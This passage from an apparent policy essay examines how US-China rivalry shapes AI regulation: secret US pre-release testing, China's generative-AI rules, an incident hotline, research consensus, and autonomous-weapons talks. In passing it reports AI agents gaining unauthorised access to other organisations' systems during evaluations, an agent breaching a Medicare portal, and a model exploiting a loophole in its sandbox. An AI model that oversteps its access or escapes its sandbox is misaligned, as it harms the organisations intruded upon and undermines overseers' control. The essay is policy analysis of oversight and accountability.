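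Some people doubt that security was the real reason. One comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic after almost a year of feuding over safeguards on military uses of Claude. That would explain why the administration acted against Anthropic first, but it is a weaker explanation for the limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later. Transformer itself calls the system arbitrary and notes that Anthropic had argued for giving the government power to block unsafe releases, though not in this form.

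Outsiders can't easily check how the system works now. In early August the administration reportedly finalised the framework for pre-release testing but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. There is a decent case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker might learn from them. The case for hiding which models the framework covers, or what happens when one fails, seems weaker. If an agent built on a tested model later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can't find out whether officials had foreseen it.

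Secrecy also makes it difficult to hold the government to account, because pressure applied in private is much harder to challenge than an open demand. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over what its models may output. Just Security observes that the June order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing, so courts would quickly block an open attempt to impose it.

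In public, Trump kept opposing new rules. Asked about tighter regulation in September, he answered, "whoever wins AI wins". Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability on its own scale. In the same remarks, Trump called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said their scenarios would not happen, according to Chen. He did say he would put guardrails in place.

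Two weeks later he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The Justice Department can prosecute a scammer who uses an agent, but it is poorly placed to deal with accidents an agent causes. The main federal hacking law covers intentional access, so American prosecutors would have the same trouble proving intent as Australian prosecutors would over the Medicare breach.

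### What China asks of its companies

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States, although its companies are generally thought to be behind American ones. Its main binding rules date from 2023, before agents were common, and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If it finds users breaking the law, it has to act, keep records and report them. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put a hidden label in the files their systems generate, with the provider's name and a number for the content.

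These duties would help investigators of agents with some of their problems. If a scammer's agent sent the retired teacher a forged bank statement as a file, the label could lead the police to the vendor without a canary, provided nobody had removed the label. It would not help with other actions, such as deleting a database or transferring money. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have applied to an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

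Since November 2025, China has also required companies that run networks to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. As in Australia, this duty falls on the victim of the incident.

China's 2023 rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Their main purpose is evidently to keep control of information, and officials did not justify them by reference to the United States. The rules are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a competitive disadvantage to protect people from agents. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls China's regulations burdensome and concludes that American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction. The James Madison Institute draws the opposite lesson from the same facts, pointing to Beijing's veto over AI products and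 warning that Washington could end up copying it.

People harmed by an agent have some rights in China too. Under the 2021 law on personal information, a company whose handling of personal data causes damage must pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. In the office case, the customers would have to show the damage, but the employer would have to explain how the leak happened. This is more favourable to the customers than an ordinary negligence claim in California, where they would have to prove carelessness. The rule also gives the employer a reason to keep good records, since a company without a log will struggle to prove it was careful.

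In September 2026 China released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives guidance but creates no legal duties. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance because this trend could exceed human control. China also published the framework in English, clearly for Western readers, so it may be partly an attempt to influence other countries' rules. Still, the warning about control goes well beyond the concerns about content in the 2023 rules.

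The same month, Chinese officials dismissed some American warnings. Responding to Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. His response is poor evidence that Beijing doesn't take the risks seriously, because a Chinese official could fully agree with Amodei about the danger and still reject a plan designed to keep China behind.

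Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came closer to the race argument. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel it too. He also acknowledged a need for balance. Thorbecke's column gives reasons to doubt that the risks are so far off. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". According to an American security firm, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, so its companies face many competitors at home.

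### A hotline between two governments

The two governments have been talking again since May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous one was in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

When the two leaders met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold more talks in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments described the AI channel in almost the same words, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before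 the first AI crisis*, 2026), and nothing the governments announced put a duty on any company.

At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A hotline slows neither country down and reveals few secrets, whereas new rules for American companies might slow the United States down and reveal more. Trump accepted the hotline and resisted new rules, which is what one would expect if rivalry mainly discourages the kinds of accountability that slow a country down or reveal its secrets.

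The hotline's main weakness is that a government can pass on only what it knows. Suppose an American company's research agent gets into the records of a hospital in Shanghai, much as OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. OpenAI took about two months to discover that breach, and no law clearly required it to tell an American authority. In the Shanghai case, Washington would probably have nothing to send. Any alert it did send would go to Beijing, which might not inform the hospital. A domestic duty to report incidents would help more in this case than the hotline, and the hotline would be much more useful if both countries had such a duty.

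Two days before the leaders' next meeting, in November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call.

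Security fears after the summer's incidents are an obvious explanation for the hotline, but they can't explain the dialogue, which the leaders had agreed on in May. Trade may partly explain the dialogue. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two sides' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and expects the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Chinese state media said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

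The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that seek to control and suppress AI. Three days earlier, his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

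### Researchers agree, and Britain has a proposal

Experts from the two countries have found it easier to agree. In July 2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from a meeting Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side, and Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei on the Chinese side. They also include a research academy under China's industry ministry and government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea, but no US government agency.

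A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability, traceable identity, human oversight and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For each principle, it describes the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and the practices companies already use.

None of this is binding. Bengio and colleagues describe the main document as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and contributions from OpenAI and Huawei employees don't oblige either company to keep logs. They also say that agreeing on research priorities serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", which is probably why so many competitors could join. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. An expert consensus can't supply the stronger incentives and accountability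 mechanisms they say developers need to use those methods.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Australia, so a promise to tell foreign victims about incidents could fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. But G20 agreements are political commitments that no court enforces, and the United States would have to endorse a kind of disclosure that its president has shown little interest in requiring at home.

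### Weapons that choose their own targets

It is harder for rivals to accept accountability for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, than for office agents. A unit under attack from a swarm of drones may not have time to wait for a person to approve each strike. The records that would show who approved a strike are military secrets. An enemy also cannot check a promise of human control, since a drone may look the same from outside whether or not a person chose its target, and a software update could quickly remove that control.

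The two governments first reached an agreement on the subject in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political and has no means of verification. It also does not rule out a human making the final decision while relying on an AI system's warning that missiles are on their way. Both countries probably gave up very little by agreeing, since neither appeared to want to let software start a nuclear war.

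Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, according to Bessent, who said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise would require a person to take part whenever an AI system picks a target, but the second would let a drone hunt a single truck on its own as long as nobody considered the attack major. Being "involved" might mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

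Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He seems to see no conflict between the two claims. There may be none if both militaries have their own reasons to keep humans in charge, since commanders generally want weapons they can control.

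Wider agreements have been less successful. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles, even though they were not binding.

The largest effort to write binding rules on autonomous weapons is under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws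 of war already cover autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a draft text on AI weapons was weakened overnight. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was a promise to negotiate "an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and that mention was gone. A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

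The result partly fits the race argument, because two heavily armed states refused a limit that most others wanted. But Russia, which resisted longest, is not a leading competitor in advanced AI, and it is fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily. The United States has often preferred voluntary norms to arms treaties, whether or not it was in a race. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though it defines them so narrowly that the ban would apply only to weapons nobody can stop once they have started. Pakistan, which has a much larger rival next door, told the conference that this decision would determine whether the convention remained credible. A state that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want rules, so rivalry doesn't lead every competitor to oppose them.

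Tamper-evident records could solve a small part of the verification problem. A military could log every strike approval and give a neutral body a daily hash of the log, which would reveal nothing about its operations. If a strike killed civilians, investigators could later check that the approval record had not been changed since that day. The military would still have to agree to open the log, and the Geneva text does not require anyone to keep one.

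### Which decisions fit the race argument

| Measure | How officials invoked rivalry | Other likely explanations | Fit with the race argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| US attempts to override state laws | Against state rules | Lobbying by AI companies | Good |
| US order on pre-release access | Against the stronger draft | Fear of hacking by advanced models | Mixed: weaker than planned, but a new measure |
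| Forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models | As a threat from foreign users, at most | Security fears; a feud with the company | Poor |
| Trump's refusal of tighter rules in September | Against new rules | Lobbying; a general dislike of regulation | Good |
| China's rules on generative AI | Not as a stated reason | Political control of information | Poor |
| China's dismissal of American warnings | Against a plan to preserve the US lead | Resentment of export controls | Mixed |
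| US-China incident channel | As a reason to talk | Trade bargaining; shared security fears | Poor, unless the argument covers only costly measures |
| Blocked mandate on autonomous weapons | Indirectly, through Russia's appeal to defence interests | The war in Ukraine; American dislike of arms treaties | Mixed |

Competition does not seem to make states demand less of their companies across the board. Both governments have shown they can stop a powerful company from releasing a product, and the United States did so while its president was talking about winning.

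A narrower version of the claim fits these records better. Officials cited the rival mostly when rejecting duties that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could enforce, such as those in state laws. They were much more willing to accept measures that gave the government information or control. Rivalry can even encourage such measures, because a government that sees AI as a strategic asset wants to know what its companies have built and who can use it. These measures do little for people harmed by agents, especially foreigners.

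China's state control can be explained without a race, since its rules grew out of much older policies on information. Delays to accountability rules may not need a race to explain them either. In 2026, the European Union postponed its logging duties for high-risk AI by at least 16 months, although it is not a serious contender to build the most powerful AI. European politicians do worry about falling behind, which may have contributed to the delay, but companies everywhere dislike paying for compliance and tell their governments so.

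The timing of these events helps show how much security fears influenced policy. The June order and the action against Anthropic came before the Hugging Face intrusion, so reports about what models could do must have prompted them. By September, the public knew that American companies' agents had carried out real intrusions. If such incidents were the main influence on policy, Washington would likely have required companies to report them then. Instead, Trump left regulation unchanged and agreed to a hotline with Beijing.
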